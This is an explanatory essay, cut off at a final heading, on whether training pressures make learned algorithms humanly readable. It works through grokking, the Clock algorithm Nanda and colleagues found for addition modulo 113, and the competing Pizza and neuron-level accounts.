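# Whether simplicity and generalization pressures make learned algorithms readable to humans

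## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts the weights at random values, then repeats three steps thousands or millions of times: it runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Some trained networks correctly answer questions that were not among their examples, so their weights must carry out some general procedure, called a learned algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer these mechanisms by working out what procedure a network carries out from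 its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes.

One argument suggests that this work should get easier as networks get better at their tasks, because the pressure that makes a network useful also makes it readable. According to this argument, training favours simple solutions, and simple solutions are the ones that generalize, meaning they work on inputs outside the training examples. It also holds that simple solutions are clean, with few parts that each have a definite job, and that people can read clean solutions.

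Some researchers defend the inference. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) offers a philosophical basis for it, on the grounds that models that learn to generalize develop internal structures that compress information about the world, and that compression is closely linked to comprehension. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They think the field's success depends on a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which they formulate as a conjecture. Their caution is justified because each step in the inference can fail.

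### Modular addition and grokking

Much of the evidence comes from very small networks that learn arithmetic, most often modular addition. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15 and 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Researchers usually set p to a larger number that is prime, such as 97 or 113.

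The network receives each number as a one-hot input, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a single 1. The position of the 1 shows which symbol the input is. The list for 5 doesn't show that 5 comes after 4, is odd, or is even a number. The network can learn how the symbols are ordered only from the examples.

Many of these networks are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, moves information between positions in the input by a mechanism called attention, and processes the result in an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The simplest MLP layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies what remains by a second table. The values between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. At the end, the network computes a score for each possible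 answer, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. A network that adds on a 12-hour clock has twelve logits. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with roughly 400,000 weights on tables of operations like these, leaving some entries of each table blank for the network to fill in. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, and the network saw half the table. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the blank entries until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect on them only near step 1,000,000. Grokking is this delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training examples early and succeeds on unseen ones only much later. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do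 Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the discovery was partly an accident, because a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training.

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and later learns a general procedure for the same task. This makes it useful for studying readability, because researchers can compare the network's weights before and after the change. They still disagree about what happens in between. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) treats the delay between memorising and generalising as a search for the right subspace, a small set of the many directions the network could use. Networks that started closer to that subspace grokked sooner, and the median step at which they did so fell from 64,050 to 150.

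A network can learn a general procedure without the delay. Power and colleagues saw the delay mainly when the training set was close to the smallest that still allowed generalization. With more data, accuracy on training and unseen examples tended to rise together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this explanation to produce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to eliminate it on arithmetic-like data.

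### Simplicity and generalization are separate pressures

Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights, so a weight stays large only if it helps reduce error. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other interventions they tried. Weight decay is a simplicity pressure, meaning anything in training that favours solutions that are simpler by some stated measure. A generalization pressure, such as varied data or too little capacity to memorise, is anything that favours solutions that also work on unseen inputs.

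The two can favour the same solution. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a task whose input is a string of thirty 1s and 0s. The answer depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s, so the other 27 are irrelevant. A small network trained on 1,200 strings at first memorised them, with large weights spread over all thirty digits. Weight decay penalises large weights, so further training shrank them while slightly worsening the fit. The connections to the irrelevant digits dwindled, and when the last of them had nearly gone, accuracy on new strings rose sharply. A person can see from a chart of the final weights which digits matter. Every step of the inference holds here, but only with a suitable amount of weight decay, since the network kept memorising with too little and learned nothing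 with too much.

On other tasks, training never reaches a general solution. When Power and colleagues gave a network up to 95% of the table for the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised within the training budget. Generalization also doesn't always need a push towards simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which image-recognition networks generalized well even with weight decay and similar measures switched off. The same kinds of network could also fit randomly assigned labels, where there was nothing general to learn. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports tasks, some algorithmic, on which more complex solutions generalized better.

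Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the clearest account of how the pressures separate. They measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down. To record the right answers in a training set, one can first write down a model p and then write down whatever the model fails to predict:

total bits = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

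L(p) is the length of the model. The sum runs over the training examples, and an example adds few bits if the model gives the correct answer y a high probability for the input x. The length of the model doesn't change with the amount of data, while the sum grows with every example. A short, crude model, or sometimes memorising, therefore gives the smallest total when there is little data. As the data grows, the ‌smallest total eventually comes from the most accurate model, however long it is.

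Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. Besides the digit's shape, each picture had a colour that partly indicated the answer and a watermark that could be highly informative but came in many patterns. When colour competed with shape, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more. When watermarks competed with shape, networks relied on shape at moderate amounts of data and switched to watermarks with more. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A preference for short descriptions thus led to a shortcut when the other clue was colour and protected against one when it was a watermark.

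### Simple by which measure

Besides description length, two common measures of simplicity are the size of the weights and the number of connections, meaning nonzero weights. A solution can be simple by one measure but not by another. The legible chart in the experiment with 1s and 0s came from penalising the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The more common penalty, on the sum of their squares, favours many small weights, and on the same task it left redundant neurons. Pearce and colleagues also trained a network on addition modulo 67. Its general solution had few components when written as a set of waves, but its combined weight tables were large.

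Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that the length of a description depends on its language, so a solution that is short in one language can be long in another. Counting adjustable numbers does not solve this problem. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points that it can divide into two classes in every possible way. Classical learning theory has theorems that link generalization to the limited flexibility of a whole class of models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, so the claim that simple solutions generalize is a substantive assumption about which models are good.

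Marty and colleagues estimate a model's description length from how many examples a network needs to learn it, so "simple" means easy for that network to learn. This matters for readability because a person has different habits and building blocks, and may find the same solution long and unnatural.

Tidy structure inside a network is also an unreliable sign of what the network can do. Networks that learn modular addition are expected to arrange the numbers in a circle, but Pearce and colleagues note that some solve the task with less circular arrangements. They also trained a network that began to generalize and then went back to memorizing, even though its periodic structure remained.

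### Four senses of "readable"

Whether people can read a clean solution depends on what reading involves. Researchers have long found that one word covers several things here. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency of the whole model from transparency of its parts and of the algorithm that trained it. For learned algorithms, four senses matter:

- A person would have written it. Adding long numbers column by column and carrying the one is readable in this sense, since people devised the method and teach it to children.
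- A person can follow it once it is explained. Most of an audience would never invent a good card trick, but they understand it when the magician shows them how it works.
- A person can extract it from the weights. The everyday counterpart is a diner who tries to work out a recipe from the taste of the dish. The recipe may be short and easy to follow, and still very hard to recover.
- The account can be checked against everything the network does. Anyone can read a bus timetable, but to learn whether it is true one has to compare it with the buses.

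A procedure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a small transformer adds numbers by turning them into rotations and combining their sines and cosines. Few people would write an addition program that way, but a reader who knows school trigonometry can follow it.

Size also affects whether people can understand a model. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) observes that a person could not work out a model's decision by thought alone if it had a very large number of rules, even simple ones. The number of possible inputs affects how fully an explanation can be checked. A computer can test an explanation of addition modulo 113 on all 12,769 possible questions, but nobody can run a language model on every possible text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic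 Interpretability* nevertheless sets a standard close to the last of the four senses. It counts a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms allows people to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

### Opaque reasoning and poor reasoning

Whether training produces readable algorithms would matter less if more capable systems were bound to become readable in time. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that such systems would correct their own faults. The example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up any better off. A system able to examine and change its own design would have an incentive to remove such irrationalities, if the repair did not take too many resources, because they leave it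 worse off by its own standards.

Being opaque to people does not hurt a system in this way. A program that always adds correctly by a method no person can follow has no flaw as an adding program, and a more capable successor would have no reason to change it. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to model themselves carefully and state their goals explicitly, but that gives them a reason to be legible only to themselves, in whatever notation suits them. Greater capability should therefore remove poor reasoning but may leave opaque reasoning in place. People will be able to read the result only if readability is a by-product of training or they work for it.

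Researchers disagree sharply about the by-product. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a wide range of learners in the same world will come to use approximately the same high-level concepts, including the ones people use. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the content behind a network's opaque tables of numbers is very likely alien and would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of the ideas of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, describes a position between the two, in which concepts inside networks become crisper and easier to interpret as models improve, up to about human level, and beyond that stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

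## A small transformer that learned addition modulo 113

The best-known attempt to read a learned algorithm in full concerns a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda worked out the network's procedure from its weights and published it with four colleagues in 2023. Both sides of the argument over readability can cite the result, because the procedure is easy to follow but very unlike the way people learn to add.

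### The experiment

Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with a single layer. It takes three symbols as input, the numbers a and b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Its first table of weights, the embedding table, turns each number into a list of 128 values. The network has four attention heads, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel, an MLP layer of 512 neurons, and 113 logits. The researchers left out layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations, which made the network easier to analyse.

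The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or full passes through the training questions, and used a common method called AdamW with weight decay set to 1. The network soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Four more networks with different random starting weights showed the same delayed improvement, called grokking, at somewhat different times.

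### Addition by rotation

The learned procedure treats each number as a rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks and one hand. At frequency 1, the hand moves one mark per unit, so the number 50 turns it through 50/113 of a circle. At frequency 14, it moves 14 marks per unit. At any whole-number frequency, the hand returns to its starting point after 113 units, which is the wrap-around the task requires. In a talk titled *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda says that the circle provides "modularity for free". The network the researchers studied most closely used five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

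Let w = 2πk/113, the angle through which one unit turns the hand at frequency k. The network first looks up the horizontal and vertical position of the hand for each input:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa)

b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

Nanda explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that getting the sine values is easy for the network. It needs them for only 113 symbols, so it doesn't have to learn the sine function in general, and a lookup table can hold these values as easily as any others.

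Next, the network combines the two rotations using the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These multiplications are the hard part for a transformer because both factors depend on the input, whereas most of its arithmetic multiplies activations by fixed weights. The attention heads and the MLP layer share the work of carrying them out.

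The network then scores every possible answer c by turning the hand back through c units:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the output weights can store them. If c is the right answer, the hand returns exactly to its starting point and the cosine is 1. For every other c it is less than 1. Finally, the network adds up the cosines from its key frequencies, each with some weight α, to get the logit:

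logit of c ≈ Σ α cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 moves the hand 700 marks. That is six full circles plus 22 marks, which leaves the hand about 70 degrees past the start. The number 80 moves it 1,120 marks, or nine full circles plus 103 marks, which leaves it at about 328 degrees. The two angles add up to 398 degrees, which is 38 degrees past a full circle. The number 17 also puts the hand at 38 degrees, so the right answer scores 1. But the wrong answer 25 puts it at 35 degrees, one mark away, and scores 0.998.

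The other frequencies deal with this problem. On the frequency-35 dial, 17 and 25 are nearly opposite each other, so 25 scores −0.990 there. The table gives the scores of three possible answers, with all five frequencies weighted equally to keep the sum simple.

| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
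| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With all five frequencies weighted equally, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, which tie at 2.59. The correct answer, 17, leads them by 2.41, up from less than 0.002 with frequency 14 alone. The network converts logits into probabilities, so a tiny lead would give 17 almost the same probability as its closest rivals.

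### Four lines of evidence

The formula gives the same answers as the ordinary way of adding, so correct answers don't show that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of the formula inside the network, starting with repeating patterns. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. In the transform of the embedding table, only six had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those. The attention patterns and neuron activations also rose and fell in regular waves. The logits for all 12,769 questions could in principle contain thousands of wave components, but only 20 were large, and these were all products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies.

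Because waves alone don't show that the network adds angles, the researchers also examined the table of weights connecting the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, left under 0.55% of the table's size unexplained. Each pattern corresponds to a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Under the formula, each sum should equal cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), up to a constant. These predicted values explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the sums' variance across questions. The complete formula, with five fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

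Individual neurons provide a third line of evidence. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance. These neurons fell into groups by frequency, and each group contributed only waves of its own frequency to the logits. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for example, contributed almost nothing at other frequencies. Two of the four attention heads also computed products of waves. The other two seem to amplify the embeddings, and the researchers guess that weight decay had kept the embeddings too small.

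The last test was ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect on the loss, an error score that falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| What the researchers changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
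| Replaced the 433 neurons' activations with their wave formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Kept only the parts of neurons' activations that encode a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Removed all other frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Kept only the ten wave patterns in the neurons' output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Removed those ten patterns | 5.27 |

Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The formula therefore covers what the network needs to answer correctly. In several tests the network did better after the researchers removed whatever the formula didn't cover, which suggests what they removed was mostly noise.

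To remove a wave in these ablations, the researchers ran the network on every question, collected the results in one large table and then edited the table, rather than changing the network and running it again. On AXRP, Nanda called this a "kind of weird thing to do" and thought it reasonable to object to it.

Other networks learned the same procedure. The four with different starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, but not the same ones. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of data, added a second layer and tried the primes 53 and 109. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the procedure, but the formula explained 99.0% of the variance in the logits of a network that saw 70% of the questions and only 63.9% for one that saw 80%. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT later found that networks can also solve the task by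 a different method.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they looked for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measures they devised. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it shows how well the rotation procedure works on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed. If the network relies on memorised answers, removing these frequencies should barely raise the loss, since those answers are likely to be spread over all frequencies.

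Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases. The first phase, memorization, lasted until about epoch 1,400. The network memorized its training questions without using the key frequencies, and both the training loss and the excluded loss fell.

The next phase, circuit formation, lasted until about epoch 9,400. Accuracy on unseen questions stayed low and the training loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more and more on the key frequencies to answer the training questions. The restricted loss and the total size of the weights began to fall.

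In the cleanup phase, up to about epoch 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared and accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply. The rotation procedure already worked well by then, but the memorised answers had overwhelmed its output on unseen questions. The procedure needed smaller weights than memorisation did, so weight decay favoured dropping the memorised answers once the network could do without them.

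The boundary between the last two phases isn't sharp. Nanda pointed out on AXRP that the restricted loss also fell considerably during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving. The researchers didn't establish why the final change was so abrupt, but Nanda offered several guesses, including a feedback loop in which each part of the circuit becomes more useful as the other parts improve.

Nanda and colleagues could identify the phases only after training, because both measures depend on the key frequencies, which they obtained from the finished network. Someone watching the same training run without knowing those frequencies would have seen thousands of epochs of apparent stagnation. The researchers also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

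### What the training pressures contributed

The network grokked only when it was trained with weight decay or another form of regularization (measures that restrain a network during training). Without regularization, the excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests that the rotation circuit never formed. With less weight decay, grokking took longer. For addition modulo 53, the original weight decay of 1 was too weak, and the researchers had to raise it to 5. They suspect this is because there are only 2,809 possible questions, so memorising them takes smaller weights.

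Whether the network grokked also depended on the type of simplicity pressure. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, produced grokking in all three runs at two of the strengths the researchers tried. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes didn't produce it at any of three strengths. Pearce and colleagues used this kind of penalty to get their legible chart in the task with 1s and 0s. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it favours using few neurons, while the rotation procedure needs many neurons working together on a few frequencies. If they are right, a pressure that makes one solution easy to read can prevent a network from finding a different one.

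The amount of data also mattered, as it had for Power and colleagues. When trained on 10% or 20% of the questions, the network had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. It grokked with between 30% and 50%, and generalized at once with 60% or more. The networks that generalized without a delay also learned the rotation procedure.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) gave a new explanation of why regularization was necessary, tracing the failure without it to a rounding error. Once a network answers all its training questions correctly, it can still reduce the loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. To turn logits into probabilities, the computer adds up their exponentials. Eventually the exponential for the right answer is so much larger than the others that they are lost when the computer rounds the sum. The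 loss on that question then becomes exactly zero, and the network can learn almost nothing more from it.

When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked addition modulo 113 without any regularization. The networks' weights grew substantially during training, so generalization doesn't require weights to shrink. Small weights may still help explain why the solution consists of waves, and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem to that effect for a simplified network.

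Prieto and colleagues also replaced the one-hot lists with a random 14-digit binary code for each number, which made the examples harder to memorise. The delay disappeared, and accuracy on training and unseen questions rose together. Grokking in modular addition therefore depends partly on how the experimenter encodes the numbers.

### Would a person have written it?

The ordinary rule for addition modulo 113 is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. For 50 and 80, the first step gives 130 and the second gives 17. Someone following the network's procedure on paper would have to compute 565 cosines, one for each combination of 113 possible answers and five frequencies. A reader might conclude that no human would write such a program.

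Spencer Becker-Kahn challenged this impression on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness' of the Nanda–Lieberum addition modulo 113 algorithm*. The ordinary rule works on quantities, but the network receives only one-hot lists. Write 1ₐ for the list that stands for a, so that 1ₐ(t) equals 1 when t = a and 0 otherwise. The network's task is to turn the lists for a and b into the list for their sum. A standard operation called convolution does exactly that:

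(1ₐ ∗ 1_b)(t) = Σ 1ₐ(t − s) · 1_b(s) = 1ₐ₊b(t), summed over all s

A term in the sum is zero unless s = b and t − s = a, so the only 1 is at position t = a + b, modulo 113. Convolution combines every entry of one list with every entry of the other, but after a Fourier transform it becomes a separate multiplication at each frequency. In mathematical terms, the transform diagonalises convolution, and it is essentially the only change of basis that does this for all convolutions at once. On this view, sines and cosines are the natural choice for a model whose inputs are one-hot lists and which works mainly by multiplying them by tables of weights.

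One commenter objected that this explanation would also apply to ordinary addition. Adding one-hot numbers without wrap-around is also a convolution, but the commenter expected a network trained on that task to recover the size of each number and add the sizes. The commenter admitted that the evidence was thin, because the main experiment cited used a network whose design practically forced that solution. If the prediction is right, the wrap-around in the task matters at least as much as the form of the input.

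Another commenter gave a simpler defence, that people teach modular arithmetic with clocks and this network does arithmetic on a 113-hour clock. The sines and cosines are just the coordinates of the hour hand. Fourier transforms come up only because the network runs several clocks at different speeds, which keeps wrong answers from scoring almost as high as the right one. At the last step, a person would read the answer off the dial, whereas the network tests how far back each possible answer would turn the hand. Quanta Magazine stresses another difference, that the network does not count its way round the dial as a small child would.

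A third commenter objected that the post was explaining why the algorithm was natural nine and a half months after Nanda and co-author Tom Lieberum had described it. The commenter would have been far more impressed by a prediction. Becker-Kahn replied that mathematics often starts from an observed phenomenon and only later yields predictions, and that the post had never called the algorithm obvious. The commenter accepted much of this and agreed that finding the right frame was progress.

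The objection is reasonable, because almost any procedure can look natural once somebody has found the right description. But some evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. Nanda said on AXRP that a researcher at DeepMind had come up with the algorithm independently. According to a LessWrong comment, the researcher had been asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. So a person could design the procedure when asked to work within a transformer's constraints.

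Draper had also designed a close relative of the network's algorithm long before anyone studied grokking. His *Addition on a Quantum Computer* (2000) proposed adding two numbers by taking the Fourier transform of the first, using the second to rotate it, and transforming the result back. This saves memory, which is scarce on a quantum computer, because it needs no temporary carry bits. *Quantum Algorithm based on Quantum Fourier Transform for Register-by-Constant Addition* (2022) describes the method as addition modulo 2^N, where N is the number of quantum bits, so its sums wrap around too. Draper remarked that the ideal way to add on a quantum computer might not resemble the ordinary one.

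Other human designs are similar. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) presents a way to represent whole numbers as long vectors based on their remainders and do arithmetic on them entry by entry. After the network's algorithm became known, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gave formulas for setting the weights of a small modular-addition network without training. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* says that the number circles in language models may seem alien but rest on a common mathematical technique.

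People have written addition by Fourier transform for machines that perform rotations easily, so the claim that no human would write this algorithm is false as stated. A programmer with an ordinary computer, which represents numbers as quantities and subtracts in one instruction, would have no reason to add this way. Whether the algorithm passes the first test of readability depends on the machine and the form of the input, and the experimenters chose both here.

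### Following, extracting and checking it

The procedure is much easier to follow than to invent. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, said it made a lot of sense once one had seen it. The explanation is less complete at the level of neurons. It gives formulas that closely match what most neurons compute, but the neurons only add weighted inputs and replace negative results with zero. A reader who has followed the trigonometry may still wonder how these operations multiply two cosines.

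Extracting the procedure was harder. Nanda spent a week and a half studying the weights before he worked it out, and another week or two refining the account. He said on AXRP that the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He made the breakthrough when he noticed that the network's activations looked periodic and tried a Fourier transform on them. This worked because mathematicians already had a tool for the kind of structure in the network. Before the transform, the weights would have looked like 113 columns of unrelated numbers.

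The conditions were also unusually favourable. The network had one layer, performed one task with a single circuit, and lacked a standard component that would have complicated the analysis. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the work took a lot of manual effort and that it was unclear whether such methods would scale to large models. They also left open whether all of those models' sophisticated behaviour has an explanation that people can understand. Their success shows that people can extract a clean algorithm from a network's weights, but it gives little evidence of how often they could do so in a bigger network.

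This case does best on checking. The formula and the network agree on practically all 12,769 answers, but less well on the details. About 5% of the variance in the logits remains unexplained, 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency description well, and the embedding table contains a sixth frequency that the network does not significantly use. When the researchers substituted the formula's logits for the network's own, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula does the task slightly better than the network. The formula is enough to predict the network's answers, but finding its exact confidence in each one would still require running the network.

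## Later and competing accounts of the same kind of network

Nanda and colleagues left open how the neurons of the MLP layer multiply two waves. Other researchers have since re-examined that step and the rest of the procedure in networks of almost the same design. There are now five further accounts of modular addition and three of a related task in which a network combines two rearrangements of a few items.

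These accounts differ in two ways. Some make incompatible claims about what a network computes, such as whether it multiplies two cosines or adds them. In that case somebody has misread the network, and a measurement can show who is right. Others describe the same computation at different levels of detail and may both be correct, just as a program can be described as sorting names alphabetically or by listing its machine instructions. This kind of difference means only that people can read the network in more than one way.

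### Adding angles or averaging points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can weight the two numbers differently depending on what they are. The other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight, so it can only add their embeddings. Both networks learned to place the numbers around circles. The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the procedure that Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock because it adds angles. The network with constant attention used a different procedure, which they named the Pizza.

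A 12-hour clock face shows the difference. To add 2 and 3, the Clock adds their angles, 60° and 90°, and gets 150°, the position of 5. The Pizza takes the point halfway along the straight line between 2 and 3, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 75°, and then doubles that direction. Other pairs that add up to 5 give the same result:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
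|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 75° | 0.97 | 150° |
| 1 and 4 | 75° | 0.71 | 150° |
| 12 and 5 | 75° | 0.26 | 150° |
| 11 and 6 | 255° | 0.26 | 510°, or 150° past a full circle |

For a given sum, the midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each of the twelve possible sums has its own line, and together the lines divide the disc into slices.

The distance from the centre enters the Pizza's scores. With w = 2πk/59, the logits for an answer c at one frequency are:

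Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints fall on the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish these sums. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network's embeddings, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

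Zhong and colleagues tested predictions on which the two formulas differ. In the Pizza, the logit of the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are. Their measure of "distance irrelevance" is near 0 if this distance explains most of the variation in that logit, and near 1 if it explains little. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also measured how a small change to each number's embedding affected the logits. The two effects were almost identical with constant attention (99% similarity) but very different with ordinary attention (33%), as one would expect if only the network with ordinary attention multiplied its inputs. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

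"The Clock and the Pizza" showed that training on modular addition can produce more than one algorithm. Networks switched sharply between the Clock and the Pizza as the proportions of constant and ordinary attention changed, and the width of the network also mattered. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Once explained, the Pizza is about as easy to follow as the Clock. But the embeddings form circles in both cases, so a researcher who knew only the Clock could easily have mistaken a Pizza network for a Clock network.

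### How the neurons double an angle

Earlier work had established what the Pizza's doubling step does but not how the network does it, and the same was true of the Clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote that earlier researchers had treated this layer as a black box. Yip and colleagues studied transformers with constant attention and looked for the explanation in the weights.

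They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own shift, an angle φ that moves its wave sideways. The neuron receives a wave in a + b with shift φ and replaces the negative half with zero, an operation called ReLU. Its connections to the possible answers form a second wave, with a shift of almost exactly 2φ. Since the shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle, adding up the neurons is close to integrating over all possible shifts:

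∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The angle doubles because cutting off the negative half of a wave introduces a component at twice its frequency, and the output connections select that component. An integral is the area under a curve, which one can estimate by dividing it into narrow rectangles and adding up their areas. In this account, each neuron supplies one rectangle.

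In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They measured this by checking every input. They also wanted a guarantee they could calculate from the weights alone, reasoning that people who understand a mechanism shouldn't have to run it on every input to know what it does. The best error bounds they could prove were between 48% and 70%. They attribute the gap between these bounds and the measured error to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles overlap and leave spaces. Their reading is therefore accurate, but it explains much less than one would infer from the small measured error.

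They also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits of their constant-attention network, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. The Clock formula fitted better because of a weaker wave in the neurons' inputs, at twice the main frequency. This wave helps the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. The network thus carried out the Pizza with a correction that made its output look like the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles on which nearly opposite numbers come close together, but in their network these circles played little part in the final answers.

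This makes the close fit between the Clock formula and the network's logits weaker evidence for Nanda and colleagues' account of the network that adds modulo 113. The fit confirms what the output looks like, but a network can produce the same output through a different computation. Nanda and colleagues also had evidence from inside the network, and the dispute later shifted to what happens there.

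Yip and colleagues repeated their analysis on 151 networks that differed only in random starting weights and data split. In 100 of these, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In 78 of those 100, the output shift was close to twice the input shift at every key frequency, and in 54 the shifts were roughly evenly spaced. Fewer networks therefore fit the explanation's details than its general outline.

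### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

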